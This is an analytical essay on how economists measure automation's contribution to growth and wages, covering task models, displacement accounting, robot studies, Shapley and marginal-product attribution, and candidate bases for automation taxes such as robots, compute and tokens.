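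A loss of 134% means that without further automation, US productivity would have been lower in 2023 than in 1950. This can happen only because the baseline in that column is negative, which means that everything except faster-improving machines was making the economy less productive. It is hard to name anything that could have done that for 73 years, which is a reason to doubt a σ as high as 0.5 in this model.

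The last column weakens the result more, because halving the automation rate almost eliminates the machine advantage. With a 0.1-point advantage, TFP growth would fall by only about 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.035 points a year, or 3%, even if the frozen capital share fell to zero. The software industry's minimum machine advantage becomes negative, at −1.0 points. These are minimums, so automation could still have contributed much more, but the calculation could no longer show it.

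If tasks had been automated at half the rate since 1950, when machines did 33% of them, machines would have done about 64% in 2023 instead of 81%. Two careful historians could easily disagree by that much about what counts as an automated task, so half the rate isn't an extreme case.

The main result also changed between versions. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5, which they called a common choice in task models, and found a machine advantage of 6.2 points and a loss of 134%. In March they lowered σ to 0.3, citing a survey of published estimates, and the advantage fell to 3.6 points and the loss to 87%. The automation rates for all six sectors stayed the same. Jones and Tonetti had warned at the start of the January draft that the use of ChatGPT was the key "weak link" in the results, and they had not changed that part of the study by March.

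Jones and Tonetti gave rounder figures in talks. In their January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they put automation's share of past growth at "more than 50%" and mentioned Google's Gemini as a check on ChatGPT. Markus' Academy's summary of their February talk, also titled *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), gives the share as "around half".

The number may have changed again. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a July blog post, describes the model with a σ of 0.2 and an automation rate of about 2%. If σ is 0.2 and everything else is the same as in March, the loss would be between 57% and 87%.

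This range is still informative for researchers because, at the measured automation rate, more than half of TFP growth depended on machines taking over new tasks, whichever σ is correct. But a tax law would need a single figure. A levy on automation's share of growth would raise more than twice as much at σ = 0.5 as at σ = 0.1, and any company that paid it could challenge the choice of σ.

### Other ways to count automated tasks

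The automation rate is the input that most needs a second source. Martinez (2019), in *Automation, Growth and Factor Shares*, built a measure of the tasks US workers perform and used it to test a task model against labor shares by industry. In the Overcoming Bias blog post *No Recent Automation Revolution*, the economist Robin Hanson describes his study with Keller Scholl of how automation changed across all US jobs. They reasoned that a revolution driven by a new kind of technology should change both the pace of automation and the kinds of jobs it affects, and they found no sign of one. Measures like these use data about actual jobs, so other researchers can check them more easily than a chatbot's reading of history.

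Economists can also infer the automated share from industry accounts without counting tasks. Jones and Tonetti report that the economists Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu did this in 2024 by assuming that automation and better machines were the only sources of productivity growth. Jones and Liu found that in manufacturing, machines' productivity at given tasks had barely grown since 1960. Jones and Tonetti, however, find that in motor vehicles, machines improved at least 5.5 percentage points a year faster than people. The two studies cover different industries and years, but their results are hard to reconcile. Both use task models and official accounts, so the disagreement probably comes from the assumptions each made to fill gaps in the data.

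### What the model implies for AI

The accounts that Jones and Tonetti use end in 2023 for private business and in 2017 for four of the five industries, so they contain almost nothing about current AI. Jones and Tonetti project the model forward to address it.

They begin with an extreme case in which machines become infinitely productive at everything software now does, and nothing else changes. Software earns about 2% of GDP, so GDP would rise by about 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1% at σ = 0.3. If the same happened to all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be less than a fifth. The gains are small because the remaining tasks are weak links that would still limit output.

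In the full simulation, automation also speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If machines keep improving at the rate measured for private business, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. In slides from May 2026, Jones raised that figure to 13%.

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because general-purpose robots could match a typical human worker by about 2030. σ would then matter much less, since the remaining weak links would be inputs such as energy rather than human labor. The historical record cannot settle this disagreement about the automation rate. Since 1950, machines have taken over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. A new count covering the years after 2023 would show whether AI has already raised that rate,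 provided the count did not depend on one chatbot's judgment.

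## The case for measuring automation by its effect on demand for labor

Economists can also look for automation in what firms pay their workers, without listing tasks. When a machine takes over a task, firms stop paying wages for it and the labor share falls. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who developed most of this approach, distinguish automation from other technological progress by whether the labor share falls in the firms and industries that adopt the technology.

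Restrepo explains why with two effects. Displacing workers lowers the labor share. Automation also makes the task cheaper, and if tasks are poor substitutes for each other, that task then makes up a smaller part of total costs, which raises the labor share. The second effect is always smaller than the first, whatever the elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks. At the parcel depot, the label-reading machine cut the labor share from 65% to 50%. If competitors force the depot to pass its $100,000 saving on to customers, value added drops to $1.9 million and the labor share rises to only about 53%. A faster conveyor belt displaces nobody, so it can change the labor share only through the second effect.

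### Four parts of wage growth

In a 2019 article, "Automation and New Tasks", Acemoglu and Restrepo turned this idea into an accounting formula for the wage bill, the total amount that employers pay workers:

wage-bill growth = productivity effect + composition effect + substitution effect + change in task content

- The productivity effect is the growth of value added. If the labor share stays the same, wages grow in step with it.
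- The composition effect comes from spending that moves between industries with different labor shares, such as from factories to hospitals.
- The substitution effect is the change in an industry's labor share when wages rise relative to the price of capital but people and machines keep the same tasks.
- The change in task content is whatever remains. It is negative when machines take over tasks and positive when people gain new ones.

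At the depot, the wage bill fell by 23%, from $1.3 million to $1.0 million. Value added and wage rates did not change, and there is only one firm, so the first three parts are zero and the whole 23% is a change in task content.

Acemoglu and Restrepo then split task content in two. Displacement is the loss of tasks to machines, and reinstatement is the gain from new tasks in which people have the advantage, such as programming or the design work that computers made possible. For the United States from 1987 to 2017, they published these figures:

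| Part | Contribution to growth of the wage bill per person (points a year) |
|---|---|
| Productivity effect | +1.54 |
| Displacement | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement | +0.35 |
| Composition and substitution effects together (by subtraction) | +0.14 |
| Total growth of the wage bill per person | 1.33 |

New tasks offset only half the displacement. Over 30 years, the net loss of 0.35 points a year left demand for labor about 10% lower than it would have been with unchanged task content. From 1947 to 1987, displacement of 0.48 points a year was almost canceled out by reinstatement of 0.47 points from new tasks. About two-thirds of the deterioration after 1987 therefore came from faster displacement and one-third from slower reinstatement.

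These figures come closest to measuring how much income automation moved away from workers. They do not give automation's share of output, because automation also cuts costs, and the productivity effect of 1.54 points combines that gain with every other source of growth.

### How much the remainder depends on assumptions

The accounts supply the productivity and composition effects directly, but economists have to calculate the substitution effect. For a single industry it is

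substitution effect = (1 − σ) × capital share × (wage growth − growth in the price of capital)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor with the division of tasks held fixed. Acemoglu and Restrepo set it at 0.8. Suppose an industry's labor share falls by 5%, its capital share is 0.35, and wages rise by 10% relative to the price of capital. The substitution effect then raises the labor share by (1 − 0.8) × 0.35 × 10 = 0.7%, so task content must have fallen by 5.7%. The estimated fall would be 6.8% at σ = 0.5 and 4.3% at σ = 1.2.

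This range is fairly narrow, and much narrower than the one Jones and Tonetti obtained by varying σ between tasks, but it widens when machines quickly get cheaper. If wages rose by 50% relative to the price of capital, the estimated loss of task content would be 8.5% at σ = 0.8 and 1.5% at σ = 1.2. The method is therefore least reliable for industries that rely heavily on computers.

The wage growth in the formula should also exclude any improvement in workers' productivity at their existing tasks, which nobody observes. Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed that this improvement matched growth in average labor productivity, about 1.5% a year after 1987. Jones and Tonetti argue that people have hardly improved at given tasks. If Jones and Tonetti are right, the substitution effect was larger by about 0.2 × 0.35 × 1.5 = 0.1 points a year, and the net loss of task content was about 0.45 points instead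 of 0.35.

Anything else that lowers an industry's labor share, such as higher profit margins or weaker unions, is also counted in the remainder. A researcher can test for these causes one by one, but a tax on "displacement" calculated this way would charge an industry for all of them.

To separate displacement from reinstatement, Acemoglu and Restrepo also assumed that within any five-year window, an industry either automates or creates new tasks, but not both. They therefore counted any fall in an industry's task content entirely as displacement and any rise entirely as reinstatement.

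Suppose that soon after buying its machine, the depot hires four people for $200,000 to trace lost parcels, a new service for which customers pay $200,000. Its wage bill is now $1.2 million, its value added $2.2 million and its labor share about 55%. The method would record displacement of 16% and no reinstatement, but the machine actually cut the labor share by 23% and the new work then raised it by 9%. Every large industry contains firms that automate and firms that create new work, so the published estimates of 0.70 for displacement and 0.35 for reinstatement are probably both too low, although the net loss of 0.35 does not depend on how it is divided between the two.

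### Checking against robots, machine tools and patents

Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that the remainder is consistent with evidence they did not use to calculate it. In the 2019 article, task content fell more in industries that installed more robots and in those that started with more routine jobs. It rose more in industries with many new job titles.

Industrial robots are the best-documented case. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared 19 US industries and found that one more robot per thousand workers was associated with a 0.8-percentage-point fall in the labor share between 1992 and 2007. Value added rose in these industries while employment fell, as one would expect if machines were replacing people. With so few industries, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.4 points. Restrepo later gave a lower estimate, equivalent to 0.5 points.

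Restrepo reports that computer-controlled machine tools, which took over the work of semi-skilled machinists from the 1970s, also lowered the labor share of the industries that imported them. Across 49 US industries from 1987 to 2016, spending on robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery such as self-checkouts accounts for half of the decline in labor shares. That result holds after allowing for profit margins, market concentration and unionization.

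Not all investment in machinery lowers the labor share. A Finnish program subsidized factories' equipment purchases, and the firms that received the money grew without any change in their labor share or their mix of workers. Restrepo concludes that these firms bought machines to make new products, so the machines did not displace workers. This is plausible, but he also recommends that researchers confirm that a technology is automation by checking that adopters' labor shares fall. If economists apply that rule strictly, they could never find a case of automation without a falling labor share. Researchers can test the theory only if they classify the technology beforehand by what it does, as they can with welding robots.

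### Robots in 722 local labor markets

The industry results show that labor shares fell, but not what happened to the people who lost work. *Robots and Jobs* therefore also compares places. Acemoglu and Restrepo divided the continental United States into 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. Nobody had counted the robots in each zone, so they calculated its exposure:

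exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

They first subtracted the robots that an industry would have added just by growing. If 10% of a zone's jobs are in car making, which added 20 robots per thousand workers, and its other industries added none, the zone's exposure is 2.

A simple comparison of zones could mislead, because a carmaker might buy robots in response to a problem, such as union pressure for higher wages, that would have reduced employment anyway. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted US adoption from the robots that the same industries installed in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States. Factories in those countries would not buy robots because of a local American problem such as a labor dispute in Detroit. The method would still fail if something else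 affected the same industries in all these countries at once. But the exposed zones had shown no unusual trends in jobs or wages from 1970 to 1990, and other kinds of capital had no similar negative effect.

Between 1993 and 2007, US firms added about one robot per thousand workers, or 120,000 in all. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that an increase of this size lowered a commuting zone's employment by 0.39% of its population, or about six jobs per robot, and its wages by 0.77%, relative to a zone with no robots.

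Most of the six jobs were lost in construction, shops and personal services, whose customers had less to spend, so the figure doesn't measure the work that robots do. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that one robot does the work of about three people.

### Why local losses do not add up to a national total

Comparing places measures only the gap between them. Suppose employment in a town with robots falls by one percentage point relative to a town without them. The first town may have lost one point while the second stayed the same, or the first may have lost 0.4 points while the second gained 0.6 because cheaper cars left its residents with more to spend on other things. The gap is the same, but if the towns are equally large, total employment falls in the first case and rises in the second.

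To get a national figure, Acemoglu and Restrepo had to model how zones trade with each other and share profits. They assumed, among other things, that robots cut the cost of a task by 30%. With these spillovers, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of the population with jobs by 0.2 percentage points, or 400,000 jobs, and lowers wages by 0.42%. That is a loss of 3.3 jobs per robot, compared with six without the spillovers. The results changed little when they tried other reasonable values for their assumptions, but Acemoglu and Restrepo advise more caution about the national figures than the local ones.

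The same model implies that robots raised productivity in the industries that trade between zones by 0.33%. Those industries receive a quarter of consumer spending in the model, so the gain for the whole economy is less than 0.1%. By this estimate, robots had a noticeable effect on jobs and almost none on output, so a tax base designed to capture one of these effects would be a very poor measure of the other.

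The total effect on employment can differ even when displacement is similar. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues applied the method to Germany and, as Restrepo reports, found that each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, much as in the United States. Yet total employment in the exposed regions did not fall, because young people entering the labor market found work in business services. Restrepo suggests that more of the gains from robots stayed in those regions, perhaps because companies that make and install robots were expanding there.

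In a comparison of firms, French manufacturers that adopted robots increased their employment by about 10%, partly by taking business from competitors. Adding up the adopters' gains would suggest that robots create jobs, because it would leave out the losses at other firms.

Comparisons between industries have the same weakness. Restrepo cites a finding that an industry's labor share falls by 1.3 points when automation's share of its patents rises by one point. Automation's share of patents rose by about ten points in most countries between 1980 and 2015. Multiplying these figures would give a 13-point fall in the labor share, twice the decline that Eden and Gaggl measured in the United States from 1950 to 2013.

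### Automation and the US wage structure

Acemoglu and Restrepo's most ambitious estimate covers all kinds of automation. In their 2022 article "Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality", they divided US workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and birthplace, and tested whether the groups that lost the most tasks to automation fell behind in pay. They attributed 50–70% of the changes in the wage structure since 1980 to automation.

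No survey records how many tasks a group has lost. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Supplement to "Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality"*, define the loss as

task displacement = sum over industries of (share of the group's wages earned there × the group's relative concentration in routine jobs there × percentage fall in the industry's labor share)

Suppose a group earns 20% of its wages in car making and is 1.5 times as concentrated in that industry's routine jobs as the average worker. If the industry's labor share falls by 30%, car making contributes 0.20 × 1.5 × 30% = 9% to the group's task displacement. Restrepo reports that, on this measure, workers in the lower and middle parts of the wage distribution lost 20–30% of their tasks after 1980, while those with postgraduate degrees lost almost none. The wages of a group that lost 10% of its tasks fell by 15% relative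 to those of other groups.

The formula uses the labor share to detect automation, so it would count a fall in that share caused by higher profit margins as tasks lost to automation. To reduce this error, Acemoglu and Restrepo also calculated a version that uses only the part of each industry's decline that robots, software and dedicated machinery can account for. This version is more credible, though it still assumes that those machines caused the declines they accompanied.

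*Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) added a measure of new tasks. The relative wages of groups that lost 10% of their tasks to automation fell 12%, and those of groups that gained 10% in new tasks rose 8.5%. Automation and new tasks together account for 67–84% of the changes in wages between groups from 1980 to 2016.

This is automation's share of the differences in wage growth between groups, not of wage growth itself. If automation raised everyone's pay by 5%, the gaps would be the same, and Acemoglu and colleagues note that their comparison leaves out such general gains. Policymakers designing compensation could use the results to identify who lost most relative to others, but not to set the total amount owed.

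Economists again need a full model to estimate the general gain. Restrepo reports that in the model from the 2022 study, automation raised the overall level of wages by about 6% after 1980. In this kind of model, the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) equals the rise in wages multiplied by the labor share. With a labor share of 0.65, the TFP gain is about 4% over 36 years, or 0.1 percentage points a year.

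Jones and Tonetti estimate that TFP growth would have been about 1.0 percentage point a year lower without new automation, ten times Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate. Jones and Tonetti start from an earlier year, but the estimates differ mainly because they count different things. Acemoglu and Restrepo count the saving when a machine replaces a worker and treat the machine's later improvement as a separate kind of progress. Jones and Tonetti assume the switch itself saves nothing and credit automation with the improvements that follow.

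### Applying the method to AI

Restrepo wrote in 2023 that researchers could not yet say what share of workers' tasks machines had taken over in the previous ten years, or whether the pace had increased since the 1980s. He also left open whether AI mainly replaces people in particular tasks, which would count as displacement, or makes the people who use it more capable, which would not.

Economists would need to change these measures before using them to answer this question for AI. The 2022 formula assigns losses to people in routine jobs, but language models can also do non-routine work such as writing and analysis, and Restrepo notes that well-paid workers may be the most exposed. The 2019 split uses five-year windows, and the first full window after ChatGPT's release does not end until late 2027.

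Companies also mostly rent AI as a service, which hides part of the displacement. If the depot rented its label-reading AI, its value added would fall along with its wages, and the formula would give a 15% fall in task content instead of 23%. In the national figures, the rest of the displacement would look like a composition effect, a shift in spending from parcel depots to an AI industry that employs few people.

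## The case that no single share exists

Each estimate so far divides output growth, productivity growth or a change in wages between automation and other causes. An older argument is that when people and machines make a product together, the product can't be divided into a part due to each. If that is right, better data would not help, because the machines have no separate share of output to measure.

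In *The Principles of Political Economy*, first published in 1848, John Stuart Mill argued that when two things are both indispensable to a result, it means nothing to say how much of it each produced. He compared this to asking "which half of a pair of scissors has most to do" in cutting, or whether five or six contributes more to thirty. He was replying to writers who had claimed that nature contributes more to farming than to manufacturing.

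Mill also discussed the automation of flour milling. People once made flour by pounding grain between two stones, then by turning one stone with a handle, and eventually they let wind or falling water turn it. Mill argued that handwork depends on natural forces too. Hand-woven cloth, for example, holds together only because its fibers cling to each other. He therefore called it an illusion that nature now does work people used to do alone. The water mill did change how much labor a sack of flour required, and we can measure that change.

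Mill's argument is strong for totals but much weaker for small changes. If one factor grows from five to six and the other stays at six, the product rises from 30 to 36, and the whole increase is due to the first factor. If the factors grow from five to six and from six to seven, the product rises by 12. The first factor's part is 6 if it changes first and 7 if it changes second, so only one unit of the 12 is in doubt. But if both factors double, the product rises by 90, and the first factor's part could be 30 or 60. Mill's objection therefore has little force against growth accounting over a single year, but it may have more against a study covering many decades.

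### Dividing 100 orders

People and machines can often do part of a job without each other. Suppose a worker with software handles 100 customer orders a day, while the worker alone could handle 40 and the software alone could handle 10.

If the worker is already there, adding the software raises the total from 40 orders to 100, so the software contributes 60. If the software comes first, it contributes only 10. The worker contributes 40 when added first and 90 when added last. The last-added contributions sum to 150 and the first-added contributions to 50, but the actual total is 100. Neither sum matches because the worker and the software can handle 50 of the orders only together. Adding the last-added contributions counts those 50 twice, and adding the first-added contributions leaves them out.

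In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such a total. The Shapley value is the average of what each contributor adds over every possible sequence of joining:

software: (10 + 60)/2 = 35

worker: (40 + 90)/2 = 65

These do sum to 100. Each side gets what it could do alone plus half of the 50 joint orders.

Shapley proved that no other rule meets four requirements. The shares must add up to the total. A contributor that never adds anything must get nothing, and two contributors that always add the same amount must get equal shares. A contributor's share of Monday's and Tuesday's orders combined must equal its share of Monday's orders plus its share of Tuesday's.

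Nothing about the order desk makes these rules true, though partners dividing a profit might well accept them as fair. A company that employed the worker for years before it bought the software could reasonably credit the software with 60 orders and the worker with 40. Another company might divide the total in proportion to what each can do alone, which gives the software 20 and the worker 80. Both divisions also sum to 100, and no further observation of the desk would show that 35 for the software and 65 for the worker is correct.

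The Shapley value also depends on what counts as one contributor. Suppose the software is counted as two contributors, a program and a computer, and neither does anything without the other. The worker then adds 90 orders only when joining after both of them, which happens in a third of the possible sequences instead of half. In the rest, the worker adds 40. Although the work itself hasn't changed, the worker's value falls from 65 to about 57, and the combined value of the program and computer rises from 35 to about 43. A law that used this method would have to define what counts as a single machine.

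### What one more unit adds

Market payments offer another way to divide output. In *The Distribution of Wealth* (1908, first published 1899), John Bates Clark argued that competition tends to give each input "the amount of wealth which that agent creates". He reasoned that competing firms pay each input its marginal product, the amount that one more unit of it adds to output. Wages would then equal the part of the product traceable to labor, and interest the part traceable to capital.

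Earlier economists had doubted that such payments, worked out separately for each input, would add up to total output. As HET Website's *The Neoclassical Theory of Distribution* recounts, Clark gave only a loose verbal proof that they would. Philip Wicksteed supplied a mathematical one in 1894, and A. W. Flux pointed out that it was an application of a theorem by the 18th-century mathematician Leonhard Euler. If multiplying every input by some number t always multiplies output by t^r, then

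r × output = (labor × marginal product of labor) + (capital × marginal product of capital)

Under constant returns to scale, r is 1 and the payments equal output. They would total 110% of output if r were 1.1, which is more than any firm could afford, and 90% if r were 0.9, which would leave a tenth of output over.

Imagine that the order desk grows into a company with 100 workers and 100 software licenses, and that

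orders = 40 × workers + 10 × licenses + 50 × √(workers × licenses)

With one worker and one license, this formula gives the same 100, 40 and 10 as before. With 100 of each, the company handles 10,000 orders a day. One more worker would add about 65 orders and one more license about 35. If the company pays the value of 65 orders for each worker and 35 for each license, it pays the value of 6,500 orders for workers and 3,500 for licenses, which adds up to exactly 10,000.

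Wicksteed's proof that the payments to inputs add up to total output seems to answer the double-counting objection, but it doesn't show that the payments measure how much output depends on each input. According to *Economic essays*, a volume in honor of Clark, the economist John Hobson had objected that the last worker's output is the joint result of all the workers and their equipment, so any attempt to separate individual contributions would count some output twice. The volume concludes that Wicksteed disproved this mathematically.

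Without any licenses, the company would handle 4,000 orders a day, 6,000 fewer than it does now. The first license, shared among 100 workers, adds 510 orders a day, while the hundredth adds only about 35. Since licenses are interchangeable, they all sell for what the hundredth is worth. Clark's method therefore gives the value of one more license, and multiplying that by 100 gives 3,500 orders, less than the 6,000 the company would lose without automation.

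The two figures can also move independently. Suppose the last term of the formula were 50 × workers^0.8 × licenses^0.2. The company would still handle 10,000 orders with both inputs, 4,000 without licenses and 1,000 without workers. But one more license would now add only 20 orders, so licenses would earn 20% of output instead of 35%, even though losing them all would be just as damaging. (In the original formula, the payments match the Shapley value of 35 and 65 only because the square root treats workers and licenses alike.)

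Mill had seen that payment depends on scarcity. Farmers pay nothing for air, though no crop grows without it. He wrote that land earns rent because its supply is limited, and that air would too if someone could own a limited supply of it.

David Ellerman (2025), in *Marginal Productivity Theory versus the Labor Theory of Property*, objects even to the idea that one more worker produces a marginal product. A company that wanted to grow at the lowest cost would normally buy more of every input. The order company would add a license along with each worker, and the pair would handle 100 more orders. To get the figure of 65, we have to imagine that the company hires the worker without adding a license. Ellerman shows that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, so economists can still use marginal products to explain how many workers a firm hires, but he objects to calling them "what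 labor produces".

Whether the income of software is its product matters in arguments about taxes. Ellerman quotes the economist Milton Friedman's principle for a market society: "To each what he and the instruments he owns produces." If the income were software's product, a tax on it would take something the owners' property had made, but if it is only the going price of one more license, the owners' claim to it needs another justification. Ellerman thinks that only people can be responsible for a product, and that those who work in a business should therefore own its output and owe its costs. That is a moral view about ownership, and measuring marginal products could not confirm or refute it.

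### An equation that always holds

The order company's formula is an invention. For a real economy, economists have to estimate such a production function from data, and some critics argue that the usual data cannot reveal one. The critics start from the way the national accounts define value added:

value added = (wage × labor) + (profit rate × capital)

The profit rate here is whatever income does not go to workers, divided by the value of the capital stock, so the equation is true by definition. Jesus Felipe and John McCombie (2013), in *Aggregate Production Functions and the Accounting Identity Critique*, rewrite it in growth rates:

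growth of value added = labor share × (wage growth + labor growth) + capital share × (profit-rate growth + capital growth)

This is the growth-accounting formula, with TFP growth replaced by a weighted average of wage growth and profit-rate growth. In the first growth-accounting example above, output grew by 3%, capital by 4% and labor by 1%, which left TFP growth of 0.95 points. If income shares stayed constant, total wages and total profits each grew by 3%, so the wage rose by 2% and the profit rate fell by 1%. Their weighted average is 0.65 × 2 − 0.35 × 1 = 0.95, the same as TFP growth, and calculating it requires no assumption about technology or competition. In *The Illusions of Calculating Total Factor Productivity and Testing Growth Models*, Felipe and McCombie (2019) call a series of well-known growth-accounting exercises "merely tautologies".

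The economist Anwar Shaikh illustrated the problem in 1974 with a joke, which Shaikh later expanded in *Laws of production and laws of algebra*. If income shares are constant, the accounting equation can be rearranged into

output = technology index × capital^(capital share) × labor^(labor share)

When the shares of wages and profits are constant, the accounting identity that output equals wages plus profits can be rewritten in the same form as the Cobb-Douglas function, the most widely used production function. Shaikh made up data for an economy whose points spelled the word HUMBUG on a graph of output per worker against capital per worker. He used the profit shares from Solow's 1957 study of the United States and followed Solow's procedure, which removes the estimated effect of technical change and fits a curve to what remains. The Cobb-Douglas function explained 99.3% of the remaining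 variation, with an exponent on capital of 0.34, equal to the average profit share. Solow had estimated 0.353 from real data.

Solow replied that the HUMBUG data were nothing like real data. When he fitted a Cobb-Douglas function to them directly, assuming steady technical change, the fit was poor and more capital appeared to reduce output. Shaikh answered that no theory requires technology to improve at a steady rate, and obtained a better fit by letting it follow an irregular path. But this required a curve with 16 parameters for 38 data points, so Solow was right that a simple production function doesn't fit every dataset.

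However, his reply does not show that a good fit reveals the technology. The economist Franklin Fisher tested this by simulating economies whose technology he knew. As Felipe and McCombie (2024) recount in *The Aggregate Production Function and Solow's "Three Denials"*, Fisher had already worked out when the production functions of separate firms combine into one for the whole economy. Among other conditions, every firm must make the same mix of products, and workers cannot specialize. Fisher deliberately broke these conditions in his simulations, so no economy-wide function existed. A Cobb-Douglas function still fitted the totals and predicted wages well whenever the labor share was roughly constant. Fisher concluded that the constant share explains the good fit, not the reverse.

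Treating capital as a single quantity is also a problem. Felipe and McCombie cite a 2009 study by the economist Daniel Wilson, who tested whether a firm's different kinds of capital can be combined into one total and strongly rejected the idea. Software was especially likely to save labor, while trucks and general-purpose machinery made labor more useful. A single "capital" term would average these opposite effects and hide the difference that researchers need to measure when they study automation.

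Jonathan Temple (2010), in *Aggregate production functions, growth economics, and the part-time tyranny of the identity*, accepts that the accounting problem is real but argues that Felipe and McCombie sometimes exaggerate its scope. The problem need not invalidate growth accounting, because the method does not rely on a good fit as evidence. It assumes that prices roughly reflect marginal products. If they do, it is unsurprising that TFP growth equals an average of wage and profit-rate growth, since the gains from higher productivity have to become somebody's income.

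Felipe and McCombie respond that this assumes the production function exists, which is the point in dispute. They are right that the national accounts cannot test that assumption, so the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere, such as from physical quantities. In simulations they ran with a colleague, estimates based on physical quantities recovered the true technology, while estimates based on money values drifted toward the income shares. Acemoglu and Restrepo's counts of robots are physical evidence of this kind, and so, in principle, is a count of automated tasks, but TFP calculated from the national accounts alone is not.

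### Questions that have an answer

A question about automation has a definite answer once it states the alternative to compare with, the period and what stays the same. The order company could ask at least four such questions about its software:

| Alternative | What stays the same | Difference the software makes |
|---|---|---|
| No licenses from tomorrow | 100 workers | 6,000 orders a day |
| No licenses, with time to hire | 10,000 orders a day | 150 fewer workers needed |
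| One license fewer | 100 workers | About 35 orders a day |
| Last year's 81 licenses | 100 workers | 690 orders a day |

All four answers are correct. The second is zero if measured in orders, because 250 people without software could handle all the orders that 100 people now handle with it. The fourth is a contribution to growth, and would have differed if the company had also hired or dismissed people during the year.

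Jones and Tonetti's answers of zero and 87% also differ because each uses a different alternative.

Even a precise question can be impossible to answer from observation. The order company could switch off its software for a day and count the orders, but nobody can rerun the US economy from 1950 without new automation. Any estimate for that period therefore depends on a model as well as on the data.

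## The case for counting automation directly and taxing the count

Governments tax gasoline by the gallon without knowing how much of GDP depends on cars. Some supporters of automation taxes want to take the same approach. They would tax a proxy, something countable that tends to grow with automation, while economists continue to debate automation's share of output.

A workable proxy needs a definition a court could apply and a record somebody keeps. It should also rise and fall with whatever the legislature cares about, such as lost wages. The main candidates are robots, computing power, tokens, revenue from AI sales, and a wage that the law assigns to the machine.

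### Robots

The International Federation of Robotics, a trade association, publishes the standard international count of industrial robots, which Acemoglu and Restrepo used in their study of local labor markets. The federation defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable arm or similar device that can do more than one job and moves along at least three axes. Its *World Robotics 2025* reports that about 4.66 million were at work worldwide in 2024, including 542,000 installed that year.

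Most automation falls outside this definition. The parcel depot's label-reading machine has no arm, so it isn't counted, even though it replaced six people. Self-checkouts, software and machines built for a single job aren't counted either. A small arm that packs chocolates counts as one robot, and so does a huge one that lifts car bodies.

The International Federation of Robotics collects shipment figures from robot makers and estimates the number in use by assuming that each robot works for 12 years. Researchers can use this estimate to compare industries, but a tax authority can't use it to find out who owns which robot. A government that wanted to tax robots would need its own register, as it has for cars.

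### Computing power

A compute tax would charge for the calculations that AI systems perform, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper in favor of token taxes, says that cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use and for what type of work. The EU's AI Act uses FLOPs to decide which models need closer regulation, but it counts those used to train a model, before the model does any work for customers.

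Electricity is easier to measure. A bill from Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon would charge data centers with a capacity of more than one megawatt 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies a tax base of 176 billion kilowatt-hours. Utilities have the meter readings, but Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) point out in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* that some facilities generate their own power that utilities don't meter. The tax would also cover the electricity that data centers use to stream films and store email.

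Irwin and colleagues object that computing is an unstable measure of the work AI takes over. In their example, a model writes the code for a website, and the model's developer finds a way to produce the same code with half the FLOPs. A tax on computing would fall by half, though the model does as much of a programmer's work as before. They prefer to tax tokens, because the number of tokens in the code would stay the same.

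### Tokens

Each AI company uses a program called a tokenizer to split text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and bills its business customers by the number of tokens. Bloomberg Government reported that Tom Steyer, while running for governor of California in 2026, proposed charging large AI companies "a fraction of a cent" for each unit of data they process.

The count depends on the tokenizer and the language. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) compares tokenizers on identical texts. The tokenizer for Meta's Llama 3 uses 7.65 times as many tokens for Tamil as for English, while the one for Google's Gemma 3 uses 1.47 times as many. For English, the highest count across the tokenizers is 1.22 times the lowest. A flat charge per token would therefore tax Tamil speakers more heavily than English speakers for the same content, by an amount that depends on which model they use. Irwin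 and colleagues would set separate rates for different model families and languages to correct for this.

The same number of tokens can also take very different amounts of computing. *Token-as-a-Utility* calculates that, for one model and chip, a token costs 22.5 times as much to produce when the chip handles a single request as when it handles 70 at once.

A token count reveals little about value or labor, as a test in *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) illustrates. Eight AI systems produced emojis to match texts in several languages. On the Bangla texts, Grok 4 Fast used an average of 295 tokens to produce fewer than three emojis, because the count included its internal reasoning. It used 124 tokens per emoji, while the other seven systems used between 1.4 and 4.4. A flat token tax would have charged Grok at least 28 times as much per emoji. The number of tokens had no significant correlation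 with the quality of the results. The test also replaced no paid work, but the token counts would have been the same if the systems had taken over the job of a paid social-media assistant.

The example also weakens Irwin and colleagues' case for preferring tokens to FLOPs. A developer can change how many tokens a model uses for reasoning without changing the finished work, just as it can change how many FLOPs the model needs.

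A tax fixed in cents per token would also take a larger share of the price as AI gets cheaper. Bontadini and colleagues estimated that the price of tokens from leading models fell by about 25% a year. If a tax of $1 per million tokens started at 10% of a $10 price, five more years of such declines would cut the price to $2.37, and the tax would then be 42% of the price. A tax set as a percentage of the price avoids this problem. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said the company would be willing to pay a 10% token tax, according to Osmonbekov.

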